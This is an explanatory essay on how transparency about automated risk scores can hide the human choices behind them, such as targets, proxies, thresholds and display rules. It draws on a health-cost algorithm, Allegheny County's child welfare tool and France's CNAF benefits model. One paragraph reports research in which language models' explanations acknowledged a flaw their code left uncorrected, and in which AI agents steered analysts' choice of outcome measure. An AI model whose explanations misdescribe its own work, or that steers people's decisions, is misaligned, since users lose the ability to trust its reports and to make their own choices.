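# What algorithmic transparency measures reveal about the human choices behind a system

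## The human choices behind a score, and the kinds of disclosure

Banks, hospitals, schools, employers and welfare agencies use automated scores to help decide whom to lend to, treat, support, interview or investigate. A scoring system computes a number from recorded information about each person, then ranks or groups people by that number. Wisconsin's education department, for example, ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the system used more than 40 facts about each middle school pupil to estimate the probability of graduating on time, and gave teachers the estimate and a label of low, moderate or high risk.

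People who receive such scores rarely know how they work, and lawmakers, courts and campaigners have asked for more openness, generally called algorithmic transparency. It covers every kind of disclosure, meaning any information about a system that reaches the public, a regulator or an affected person, from published code to a letter explaining a refusal.

The people who build a score make many choices. Some hardly matter, but for others, a different reasonable choice would have changed who got the loan, the inspection or the hospital care. A disclosure can describe a system at length and still leave out the choices that mattered. Readers may not notice, because an account of how a finished model works looks much like an account of why it works that way.

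### How people build a score

A benefits agency that cannot inspect every household it pays might use a score to choose which ones to check. Its managers want to find overpayments, but the model has to predict something narrower that appears in the records, such as "overpaid by more than 600 euros". This outcome is called the target. Often nobody has recorded the thing people care about, so the builders use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank that wants creditworthy customers and predicts the probability that a borrower will miss a payment.

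Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, trace how business staff and data scientists together arrived at a prediction target that no one person had chosen. One of the two researchers spent six months in the data science team of a large US e-commerce company. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and its project manager asked for better "quality" in these leads. Business staff decided that a good lead was one that a given dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their approval records, so the team turned to predicting credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that overlapped from one supplier to the next. Business analysts then pointed out, based on market research and word of mouth, that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting a loan. Predicting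 whether someone was above or below 500 was much easier, and it became the target. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies, in which financeability stood in for quality, dealers' decisions for financeability, and a credit score over 500 for dealers' decisions. The available data determined most of these steps. The company dropped the project when the model could not separate people close to 500, so this single-firm case is evidence of how targets come about, not of harm to borrowers.

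Such choices also go unnoticed because of how organisations divide the work. *FairTargetSim* (2024), which presents a simulator for comparing targets, observes that developers may take the target as given and focus on accuracy, while managers outside the technical team do not see the target's consequences.

The agency next needs training data, the past cases from which the model learns. Data engineers and analysts usually assemble these from whatever the organisation holds. Here the files show overpayments only where an inspector looked, so the score reflects where earlier inspectors tended to look. *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (Veale, 2017) draws on interviews with 27 people involved in public sector models in five countries. One of them, a police modeller, said the force had hardly any reports of human trafficking. After a tip-off, its intelligence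 staff looked into car washes, and the model then predicted trafficking only at car washes.

Past decisions can also change the outcomes. A child welfare office that receives a call about a child wants to know how likely harm is if it does nothing. Its records mix children it left alone with children it investigated and helped, and the help may have prevented harm. A model trained on all of them will give low scores to the kind of child who did well because of the help. The office wants E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention for a child with recorded characteristics X, but the model estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under whatever the office used to do. One remedy is to train only on the children the office left alone. This works if, among children with the same X, those left alone resemble the others, and if the office left alone some children with each X.

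*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether language models deal with this problem when an analyst asks them to write a risk model. Without a hint in the request, none of the six models in the first round did so in the child welfare and health care tasks. Five newer models did so in 23% of child welfare responses and 2% of health care responses. When the request named the target, the assumption behind it and the procedure, the rate rose to 99–100%. In 57% of the newer models' child welfare responses without a hint, the written explanation acknowledged the problem but the code did not correct it. Analysts may not correct it either. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts picked the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

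Once they have a target and past cases, the builders pick the variables, the pieces of information about each household that the model may use. One of Veale's interviewees was a contractor who built a knife-crime risk score for a city police force. After agreeing with the force on an accuracy of around 75%, the contractor cut 18,000 variables to 200, then 20, then 8. The contractor also built versions with and without sensitive variables and let the client choose.

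Even seemingly routine rules for dropping variables can matter to small groups. *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) examines a rule that keeps a characteristic only if at least 2% of the whole population has it. The rule reduced 539 variables to 236 and raised accuracy from 0.688 to 0.717, a gain smaller than the reported spread of ±0.046. But for a group that makes up 5% of the population, the rule keeps a characteristic found only in that group only if at least 40% of its members have it, and this removes most of what sets such groups apart.

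The model type is the form of rule that the computer fits, such as a table of points, a formula that adds up weighted variables, or a large collection of decision trees. Data scientists usually choose it, partly to suit their colleagues. Two tax agencies told Veale that they had the skills for neural networks but often used simpler models because the rest of the organisation would accept them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reviews earlier research and notes that equally defensible models can give the same person different scores. That research has generally not checked whether the differences still affect the outcome once a person makes the final decision.

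The weights determine how much each variable counts. In most learned models, a computer calculates them by finding the values that best reproduce the target in the training data, so they follow from earlier choices. Sometimes people round them into points or set them directly. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) describes scorecards that anyone can add up by hand from a reference table. A reader can follow all the arithmetic on such a card without learning who decided what the total should predict. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, treat the ranks and weights in tools that ration public services, such as housing for homeless people, as policy design because they shape who gets the services.

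The next choice is the threshold, the score at which the agency starts to treat a household differently. Managers set it, but often the budget determines it, since an agency with staff for a thousand visits will visit the households with the thousand highest scores. Two lenders could also use the same model and act on its scores differently. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, imagine one lender that automatically rejects anyone whose predicted chance of default exceeds 50%, and a credit union that sends everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer.

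Senior officials or politicians usually decide what action follows from a score. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) reports that Austria's public employment service proposed to sort unemployed people into three groups by their predicted prospects and concentrate support on one group, with only limited help for the other two. Another government could use the same predictions to favour a different group. Selbst and Barocas recount that Chicago sought money for a list of the 400 people most likely to be involved in violent crime by promising to provide them with extra social services, but in the end only put them under surveillance.

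### Three households and one inspection

Suppose the benefits agency has built two versions of its model. They share the same training data, variables and model type, and differ only in the target. For three households they give these risks:

| Household | Risk of "overpaid by more than 600 euros" | Risk of "overpaid by more than 3,000 euros" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 2% |
| B | 20% | 8% |
| C | 10% | 1% |

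The agency can make only one check. It will check A if it uses the first target, and B, whose risk of a large overpayment is four times A's, if it uses the second. Both targets are reasonable. An agency that wants to catch as many errors as possible will prefer the first, and one that worries about large losses will prefer the second.

When the household that gets the visit asks why, the agency answers "irregular income". This reason could apply to either A or B, because uneven earnings can lead to small or large overpayments. The agency mentions neither the target nor the capacity. If the household is A, it cannot learn from this answer that the inspector would have visited B if the line had been higher.

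Whether one choice affects the outcome can depend on the others. Here, capacity matters as much as the target. If the agency could make two checks, it would visit A and B under either target, so the choice of target would make no difference to anyone in the table.

### A target that decided who got care

The same thing happened to real patients in the United States. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained a commercial algorithm's inputs, scores and target, along with the later health of the people it scored. Outside researchers seldom get such data. Health systems used the algorithm to find patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, tools like it covered about 200 million people a year.

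The team studied primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

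At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Yet the algorithm predicted cost, its target, well for both groups. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, $5,147 and $4,995 at the median. The scores understated Black patients' need for care because, among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. The researchers attributed this difference to barriers to getting care and to poorer relations between patients and the health system.

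The study gives two measures of how much this mattered. The first is a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used how ill each patient turned out to be, which isn't known when a forecast is made, so the figure is closer to a measure of the gap than to an estimate of what a better model would achieve. The second is an experiment in which the team trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only what they predicted. Among patients at or above the 97th percentile, the Black share was 14.1% when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic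 conditions. The three models differed much less on ordinary measures of performance. The largest of these differences was in the top group's share of all costs, which was 16.5% under the cost model and 12.1% under the chronic-conditions model.

Doctors corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, against 18.3% in a simulation that followed the score and ignored race. Changing the target corrected far more. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, confirmed the result, and worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost. The excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758, with the variables and the training process unchanged.

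Nobody had hidden that the old target was cost, which was the usual choice across the industry. The Society of Actuaries had rated ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it. A published list of the algorithm's variables would have correctly shown that it did not use race. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have passed the algorithm.

A list of variables is hard to judge without knowing the target, the outcome the model is trained to predict. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used the synthetic, privacy-protecting patient data released by Obermeyer and colleagues and kept cost as the target. They trained one model on 150 variables and another on 128, which excluded past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at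 least three chronic diseases in the following year, and more Black patients.

More information made the choice of patients worse because the extra variables helped to predict the proxy. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, in the simplest case, adding a variable does harm if, among people alike in every other recorded respect, it rises with the proxy and falls with the outcome that matters, or the reverse. In their example, arrest is a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed area. If where people live has little effect on how they behave, the person in that area probably committed fewer offences to get the same record, but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore improves the forecast of arrests and worsens the forecast of crime.

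### What organisations disclose

Organisations open their systems in different ways, and each way suits a different sort of question.

| Disclosure | What it contains | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Development report | An account by the builders or their client of how they made the system | How did this system come about? |
| Code | The program that computes the scores, with or without the weights | How does an input turn into a score? |
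| Criteria | The variables or rules, sometimes with points | What counts for or against people? |
| Individual reasons | The main factors in one decision | Why did I get this result, and what could I change? |
| Audit result | Measurements of the system's outputs, often by group | Do results or errors differ between groups? |
| Model card | A short document, published with a model, on its intended uses, data, tests and limits | Is this model suitable for my purpose? |

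Only the development report is mainly about the builders' choices. The others may reveal some of those choices in passing. For instance, code can contain a threshold, and a careful model card can describe the training data. But Selbst and Barocas note that source code is of little use to people who aren't trained to read it, and that even programmers may learn little from it.

The reasons given for an individual decision have a different limit. They often come from a feature explanation, which describes how much each input moved one particular output and which software usually computes once the model is finished. Others take the form of advice, describing the smallest change in a person's circumstances that would have altered the result. Selbst and Barocas grant that such advice is valuable to the person who gets it, but they object that it takes the rules as given and shifts responsibility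 for a bad outcome from the designers to the people affected.

Organisations also disclose different things to different audiences. Veale notes that the British and Dutch prison systems publish the weights of their reoffending models, whereas a tax agency he interviewed would name the sectors it was modelling for fraud but not the weights, fearing that publishing them would make the model less useful. Another tax agency told its own auditors the target, such as bankruptcy within six months, and the population the model applied to. It withheld the risk indicators for individual businesses in case auditors based their investigations on those instead. Household A, by contrast, was told its risk indicators but not the target or the population.

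### Rules too complex to grasp, and rules that defy intuition

Most people who demand explanations assume that models are hard to understand because they are complicated. Selbst and Barocas separate two difficulties. They call a model inscrutable when its rules are so numerous and entangled that nobody can follow them. The test is whether a person could work out the output from the inputs in their head. That becomes harder with more variables, and harder still when the output changes at an uneven rate as an input increases, rises and then falls, or jumps suddenly.

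A model is nonintuitive when people can understand its rules but cannot see why those rules should hold. One example, from the legal scholar Pauline Kim, is a finding that employees who installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. The rule is easy to understand, but it doesn't show whether the link reflects something about the employees' character or is a coincidence.

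Simpler models and good summaries help with inscrutability. When a rule seems strange, people tend to rely on intuition, which sometimes works. Researchers found that a model had linked asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia. Anyone who knew the two illnesses could see that something was wrong, and it turned out that asthma patients went to hospital earlier and got more intensive treatment there. If the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead, Selbst and Barocas remark, it would have been much less obvious what to make of it. Machine learning is useful because it finds patterns that people would not have guessed, so intuition fails in the odd cases.

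They conclude that judging such rules requires an account of how people developed the model: the aims and constraints they worked under, how these shaped the model, and how the organisation uses its output. They use credit as an example. A lender that wants to avoid defaults will predict default, while one that wants to maximise profit may predict profit per applicant. A lender that hopes to reach people other lenders overlook may also predict default but buy different data. A borrower who saw only the finished formula could not tell which options the lender had rejected.

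The health-care algorithm suggests that this conclusion also applies to ordinary-looking models. Nobody is surprised that past illness and spending predict future spending, and people relying on intuition would have approved every rule in the model. Selbst and Barocas warn that intuition can lead people to accept false findings that fit their existing beliefs, but their argument relies on strange cases. Familiar cases may be more dangerous because no one thinks to question them.

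In practice, the account may not exist. At the company that Passi and Barocas studied, the target emerged from a series of small adjustments between teams, and they found that people rarely made such choices with explicit ethical considerations in mind. An organisation like that may never have recorded its reasons, and any it writes down afterwards will probably be tidier than what happened.

### Stated, reasoned, tested

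Three questions about each choice allow a reader to compare disclosures as different as a computer program and a refusal letter. Is the choice stated, so that a reader can find out what the builders chose? Is it reasoned, meaning that the disclosure gives the builders' reasons and the alternatives they rejected? Is it tested, so that a reader can see how outcomes depend on it? The second question follows Selbst and Barocas, who want developers to record which options they considered and rejected, and why.

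The benefits agency states its choices if it publishes that its model predicts overpayments above 600 euros and that it can make one check. It gives reasons if it adds that it considered a threshold of 3,000 euros but chose the lower one because, say, families can repay small debts more easily. For the choice of threshold to count as tested, the agency would have to run both models and report that the 3,000-euro model would have selected B for the check instead of A.

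An organisation can do one of these without the others. In the health-care case, the target was widely known in the industry, and there were decent reasons for it, because the programme existed partly to save money and insurers had good records of cost. But no one before Obermeyer and colleagues had changed the target to see which patients moved up or down the ranking.

*One Model Many Scores* (2023) proposes a systematic way to do this, called multiverse analysis, which has roots in psychology. The analyst writes down the decisions that builders normally make without thinking about them, varies them, and records how the results change. In a trial on predicting public health care coverage, decisions about how to evaluate a model were enough to give the same model very different fairness scores. Someone who wanted to make a discriminating system look fair could therefore choose whichever evaluation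 did so. A test result also needs a statement of how the tester arrived at it. With the same scores, the health-care algorithm looked fair to anyone who compared costs and unfair to anyone who compared illness.

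## Allegheny County's child welfare score: a documented tool with choices in the footnotes

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million people. Its child welfare office runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and hotline staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. The tool estimates the probability that a court will remove a child from home and place them in foster care within two years of the call. Its developers turned that probability into a score from 1 to 20, which staff consult when they decide whether to send an investigator.

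Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of any report that alleges abuse or severe neglect, and such reports made up 17% of the county's total in 2015. The score matters for the others, most of which concern neglect. Between 2010 and 2016 staff investigated 48% of these and closed the rest. They could already look up a family's history in a county database that links child welfare records with those of the jail, the probation office, mental health services and benefits programmes. But the county could not ensure that they looked, or that two workers treated the same record alike.

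### What the county published

Few agencies publish as much about a score as the county's Department of Human Services (DHS). Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) collects eight documents, including the developers' 2017 report on Version 1, a report on Version 2, an ethical review with the department's reply, and outside evaluations of how the county introduced the tool and what effect it had. Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) addresses some awkward subjects, such as whether technical problems affected the evaluation. Both development reports list the variables and offer the weights on request. The department also invites researchers to use its data, as it describes in its *Allegheny County Department of Human Services Response to Independent Reviews* (2020).

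Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who reviewed the tool's ethics, approved it. They said that since the tool was more accurate than current practice, not using it would raise ethical problems of its own, and Allegheny County DHS agreed in its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017). The department calls this review independent, but the developers' 2017 report names both reviewers as members of the consortium that won the contract to build the tool.

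### The target, and the decision to leave out race

The 2017 report contains much of what Selbst and Barocas ask for on the choice of target, including the options that the developers rejected. The developers would ideally have predicted harm to a child if nobody stepped in, but they wrote that agencies never have records of children whom everyone left alone. Confirmed maltreatment had no useful definition for neglect reports. Deaths and near-deaths were too rare to model, with 21 children in about five years. Two candidates remained: whether someone would report a child again after staff closed the first call, and whether a court would remove a child after an investigation. Version 1 predicted both and showed staff the higher score.

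Version 2, which the county introduced in late 2018, predicts only removal. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) give several reasons in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* for dropping the score for repeat calls. A custody dispute could produce repeated calls and therefore a high score. Black children are more over-represented among calls than at any later stage. And when the developers compared scores with hospital records of injuries, the score for repeat calls added nothing to the score for removal.

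Removal is a proxy, because it depends on what both officials and parents do, so the developers checked the score against the hospital records. Under Version 1, 3.14% of children with a score of 20 had a hospital visit for physical assault, compared with 0.18% of children with a score of 1. The gap was far smaller for accidental falls, at 5.25% compared with 3.79%. This is good evidence that the score tracks real danger to some extent.

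In Version 2, a high-risk rating was associated with 60% higher odds of a hospital visit for an abusive injury among non-Black children but only 23% higher odds among Black children, so the same rating was weaker evidence of injury for a Black child. The developers also tested whether the rating was linked to cancer, which abuse does not cause. They found no strong link overall and concluded that the tool picks out only abuse-related injuries. But in their breakdown by race, non-Black children rated high-risk had 68% higher odds of a cancer visit, which undercuts that conclusion.

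The developers handled race more thoroughly than any other variable, and the county stated its choice, gave the reason and published what the alternative would have done. The developers built Version 1 with and without race, and both models placed 49% of the deaths and near-deaths in the group that staff would have to investigate. Black children made up 56% of that group with race in the model and 51% without it. The developers recommended leaving race out, but warned that criminal justice records would still carry some of its influence into the score.

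### "Rather arbitrary"

The developers began with more than 800 variables and kept 112. They fitted a model to 76,964 records, each covering one child in one report, and dropped every variable with a t-ratio below 1.6. A t-ratio is an estimated weight divided by its standard error, so a low value means the weight is hard to distinguish from zero. The developers then refitted the model on 50 random samples, each with 30% of the records, and kept the variables with t-ratios above 2.2.

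In separate footnotes, the developers call the first and second cut-offs "rather arbitrary". They reached the second by "trial and error".

The developers were candid in the footnotes, which many others would have left out, but they omitted useful details. They tried higher and lower cut-offs and could see which variables each one added or removed, yet they published neither those lists nor the number of families whose scores would have changed. A different cut-off might have changed whether a parent's mental health diagnosis counted towards an investigation.

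Version 2 dropped both cut-offs. Its developers used LASSO, a method that selects variables while fitting the model by penalising large weights and setting many of them to exactly zero. It kept 126 of the 451 variables. The developers still had to choose the strength of the penalty, and they took the strongest one that kept the model's accuracy within one standard error of the best.

The tool's developers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who stayed at home. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. LASSO reached 0.760, about the same as two more complicated methods. The developers preferred LASSO partly because its simple list of weights is easier to check for faults. They also disclosed that they had overstated Version 1's accuracy because some children in the training data had siblings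 in the test data.

### An audit with the county's own data

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit group of statisticians, spent more than a year examining the tool. According to HRDAG (2023), the work began with a concern that the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities. The ACLU published the results in 2023 in *The Devil is in the Details*.

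The department gave the auditors access that few outside researchers get. They received anonymised records of reports from 2010 to 2014, with roughly 800 variables, three months of live data from earlier in 2021, and the weights of Version 1, Version 2 and the model in use in July 2021. They call this last model Version 2.1, because it was a light update of Version 2, and ran nearly all their tests on it. They also had the weights of Version 3, which the county was using by 2023, but not its training data, although they believed that several of the same choices still shaped it. Their records differed slightly from those used to build Version 2. The percentages that follow therefore describe one version of the tool applied to old calls, and may not hold for families who come to the county's attention now.

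Even the version in use on a given date is hard to establish. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) dates Version 3 to July 2019, but two years later the county gave the auditors an updated Version 2 as its current model.

### From a probability to a label

The developers ranked the children in their test data by predicted probability and divided the ranking into twenty equal groups, so a score of 20 means a child's estimated risk falls in the top 5% of those earlier cases. By the developers' figures for Version 2, only about 55% of cases with that score ended in a removal within two years, and earlier research cited by the ACLU put the share below half, though a hotline worker could easily read 20 out of 20 as near certainty. In 2018 a research team that included the tool's lead developer called the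 use of twentieths "not a principled decision". The auditors kept these bands in all their comparisons, so their results do not show how staff would have acted on a plain probability.

The model scores every child in a household, but staff see a single result based on the highest score. In the county's figures, scores of 18, 19 and 20 are defined to cover 15% of children, but 24% of calls met the rule for "high risk" because one child is enough to qualify a call. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a household with three children would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.85³) of at least one score that high. Siblings share much of their recorded history, so the true figure is lower, but larger households still have more chances to reach the threshold.

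The auditors illustrate the choice with a hypothetical family whose children, aged 5, 10 and 15, have scores of 5, 10 and 18. Someone has phoned about the five-year-old.

| Display rule | What the hotline worker sees | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Every child's score | 5, 10 and 18 | The worker decides |
| The alleged victim's score | 5 | The worker decides |
| The highest score | 18 | The worker decides |
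| A household label, as the county uses | "High risk", with no number | An investigation, unless a supervisor overrides it |

The table assumes that the county attaches a default decision only to the label. The predictions are the same in every row. The child who prompted the call has a score in the lowest quarter, but under the county's rule the family faces an investigation because of an older sibling whom the caller may not have mentioned.

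The county scores every child on a call because its staff must assess them all, under a policy older than the tool. Staff also told the developers that the database records who is the "victim" somewhat arbitrarily. These are reasons not to show only the alleged victim's score, but they don't favour a single label over three separate numbers. One could argue for the label on the grounds that a family with one child in serious danger needs a visit, whoever the call was about. The developers may have made that argument, but their 2017 report mentions "considerable debate" about the display and then gives only the decision. Showing more is feasible. *Better Together?* describes a tool by the same lead developer in another county, which lists each child's score and displays the highest most prominently.

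 Hotline teams in that field experiment, which *Better Together?* (2025) reports, consulted the scores and then deliberated until they agreed.

The choice of display affects Black and non-Black families differently. When the auditors gave each child a separate score, Black and non-Black families received most scores at similar rates. When they applied the county's household rule to the same predictions, 33% of Black households were classified as high risk, compared with 20% of non-Black households. (Like the county, they counted a household as Black if the records listed at least one person on the call as Black.) Family size does not explain the gap, since Black households had higher scores on average than non-Black households of the same size.

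The display also affects how accurate the tool appears. The developers tested it child by child, although staff use it household by household. The auditors tried different combinations of ways to show scores and count removals, and the tool often did best when they measured it as the county had. When they measured it in ways closer to how staff use it, it sometimes had a lower AUC, more false alarms and wider racial gaps.

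### Records that a family cannot change

The auditors tested the choice of data by removing one set of variables at a time and retraining the model. Removing juvenile probation records lowered the AUC only from 0.739 to 0.737, but the share of families with such a record whom the model labelled high risk fell by over 10%. Because 27% of Black households and 9% of non-Black households have these records, the county was accepting an unequal burden for almost no gain in accuracy.

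Removing behavioural health records, which cover mental health and addiction services, had a similar effect, lowering the AUC by less than 0.01. The auditors also found pairs of people in the county's data who were identical on every variable in the model except whether the alleged perpetrator had any behavioural health history. Those with the history scored between 0 and 3 points higher. Three points can raise a child's score from 15, where a worker is free to decide whether to investigate, to 18, where an investigation is the default. The records come from public services, so a parent's private therapy probably doesn't appear in them.

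Version 2 dropped most of the behavioural health variables, along with records of public benefits. The developers explained that the data had changed format and no longer matched those they had used to build the model. They said they were working to bring the health variables back, and according to the auditors, Version 3 includes diagnoses again.

Some variables record only whether something has ever happened, such as a stay in the county jail, even one that did not lead to a conviction. Parents cannot erase such a record by living differently. The jail variable applies to 65% of Black households and 40% of non-Black ones. Removing all variables of this kind again lowered the AUC only slightly, from 0.739 to 0.737. Among calls that involved five or more people, the model recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of non-Black ones, and removing the variables narrowed that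 gap only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. The main argument for dropping them is therefore fairness to parents whose circumstances have changed.

### Where the county drew its lines

The county sets default decisions for the highest and lowest scores. A household falls under the high-risk protocol if any child scores 18 or more and at least one child is young enough. Staff must then investigate unless a supervisor overrides the default and explains why in writing.

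For Version 1, the developers explained that the county had set its threshold for mandatory investigation to capture as many deaths and near-deaths as possible. The threshold captured 60 of 123 and put about a quarter of all calls in the mandatory group. In the Version 2 test data, a court removed a child within two years in 47.6% of the calls that met the high-risk rule, so slightly more than half of those families would have had a default investigation without a later removal. Whether that is too many depends on how you weigh an unnecessary investigation against missing a child at risk. Vaithianathan and colleagues published these results for the threshold the county chose, but not for a threshold of 17 or 19.

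The county has expanded the low-risk protocol, under which the tool recommends no investigation. At first the protocol covered households in which every score was below 11 and every child was at least 12, about 4% of calls. In October 2019 the county extended it to scores up to 12 and children as young as 7. A family with one eight-year-old who scored 12 therefore had no default recommendation in September 2019, but the same family had a recommendation against investigation in November. The auditors left the effects of these changes to a separate paper. The county says its leadership made the changes with input from frontline staff and its own data analysis.

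In the Version 2 report, the definition of high risk requires a child aged "16 years or younger", but the text on the worker's screen refers to children under 16. A household whose only child is 16 therefore meets only the first condition.

### The county's case

The county's main argument is that the tool improved on what its staff did before. In the developers' historical data, staff had closed 25% of the calls that the model ranked in its highest-risk group and investigated 24% of those in its lowest. Allegheny County DHS (2024), in its review of the research, puts the second figure at almost half, perhaps because it defines the lowest-risk group differently. The comparison assumes that the model's ranking is correct. It shows only that staff decisions differed from the ranking, and outside evidence such as the hospital records is needed to help show which was right.

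The developers also compared the model with a rule anyone could apply by hand, which flagged every call about a family with at least two earlier reports in the past year. The rule flagged 21% of calls, and 15% of those led to a removal, compared with 27% of the same number of calls picked by the model. This is a fair test of whether the model's complexity improves its predictions, although it still uses removal as the measure of success.

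Staff do not always follow the score. Under Version 1, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory investigations. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a period when a technical fault caused staff to see some wrong scores, and found that their decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the ones they saw. The county also limits the score's influence by never showing it to investigators. Wildeman's *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026) studied caseworkers' recorded discussions and found that workers ignored mid-range scores, paid attention to very high or low ones, and seldom changed a decision to match the score. If Allegheny's staff behave similarly, the county's defaults for very high and very low scores matter more than the scores in between.

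The department's review also reports that hotline staff did not know which data went into the score or how much each item counted, a finding from interviews by Kawakami and colleagues in 2022. Some staff reran the tool with slightly altered information to work it out. The finding is embarrassing for a county that prides itself on openness. Researchers could get the weights by asking, while the staff who used the score every day were guessing. The department has since said that it will build a training module for new staff and might show several risk scores instead of one.

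The evaluations of the tool's effects on race favour the county. The first Stanford evaluation, which followed Version 1 for 17 months, suggested that decisions became more accurate, especially about white children, but it had little statistical power. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom disclose that they built the tool, compared how decisions about Black and white children changed after its introduction. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a call about a Black child than one about a white child. The gap then shrank by 3.3 points, or 31%, and among calls with the same score it shrank by 48%. The gap in removals within three months also fell by 48%, though this was significant only at the 10% level in the comparison that used mandatory investigations as a control group. Most of the improvement came from calls with high scores, where the county's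 default applies. The department's review quotes larger reductions from a 2023 draft of the same study, such as 73% for removals.

These findings do not contradict the audit, because the evaluators compared the tool with staff working alone, while the auditors compared it with other versions of itself. A tool can treat Black families more equally than unaided staff did and still label more of them high risk than another display rule would. The evaluations are a reason to prefer the tool to the old practice, but they do not justify the household label or the probation records, because the evaluators did not vary either one.

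The county's main public defence of the tool does not address that second comparison. The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published. The department's 2024 review, published a year after the audit, does not mention it. The review does discuss parents, lawyers and social workers who feared that such tools perpetuate racism, and describes their concerns as apparently unjustified.

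### The tool in 2026

The Associated Press (2023) reported that several people filed civil rights complaints about the tool in late 2022, and that Justice Department lawyers had urged some of them to file out of concern for parents with disabilities. The developers told the Associated Press that their work is transparent and their models are public.

As of October 2026, the county presents the tool as in regular use and says it has helped other places consider similar tools. Its public description of the target has become looser than the one in its technical reports. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the web page a parent is most likely to find, describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". Another Allegheny County DHS page with the same title describes it as the likelihood of future involvement in child welfare. Neither description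 mentions that the model learned to predict a court's decision to remove a child.

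## France's family benefits agency: from partial code to a published model

Allegheny County explained its choices early and gave the weights to researchers who asked for them. France's family benefits agency, by contrast, first released fragments of retired code with little explanation. It did not publish a complete model, with reasons for the design, until January 2026.

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF) heads a network of 101 local offices, which pay family benefits, housing aid, disability allowances, a minimum income called RSA and a top-up for low earners called the prime d'activité. These payments reach 13.8 million households. Offices often pay too much or too little because the rules are complicated and people report much of their income and family situation themselves. Every month a model scores each household's risk of a large overpayment, and inspectors work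 from a list sorted by that score.

The score's apparent importance depends on which checks are counted. CNAF's press kit, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), reports that local offices made 31.5 million checks in 2024 and that fewer than 1% came from the score. But 92% of all checks were automatic comparisons with other bodies' records. The score led to 46% of inspectors' in-person checks, according to the technical note on the new model, CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). (The note also says a third of the score's 166,000 checks were in person, which would be about 60% of the 91,000 in-person checks that year, so one of the figures must be wrong.) In-person checks have the largest consequences. CNAF's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) reports that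 they led to an average correction of 5,730 euros in 2025, compared with 470 euros for a check of documents.

### What came out, and when

The French data protection authority authorised this use of claimants' data in 2010. In January 2022 the agency said in a general statement that data mining helped it choose which files to verify. In a records request, the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net (2022) asked for the statistical tables of the models used over the years and the names of any companies that had helped build them. It also asked for the reasoning behind the models, by requesting the papers and correspondence of the staff who worked on them.

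France's commission on access to administrative documents gave an opinion on the request in December 2022, and in March 2023 the agency released parts of the code of older versions. Local offices had been using a newer model since late 2019, so outsiders could see how the agency used to score people but had to guess how much had changed. The exhibits to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a court brief of 30 January 2026, include the variables and weights of the 2010 and 2014 versions. La Quadrature du Net published its analysis in November 2023. Couturier's parliamentary question, *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF* (2024), took up the group's charge of discrimination but lapsed when the member's term ended that June.

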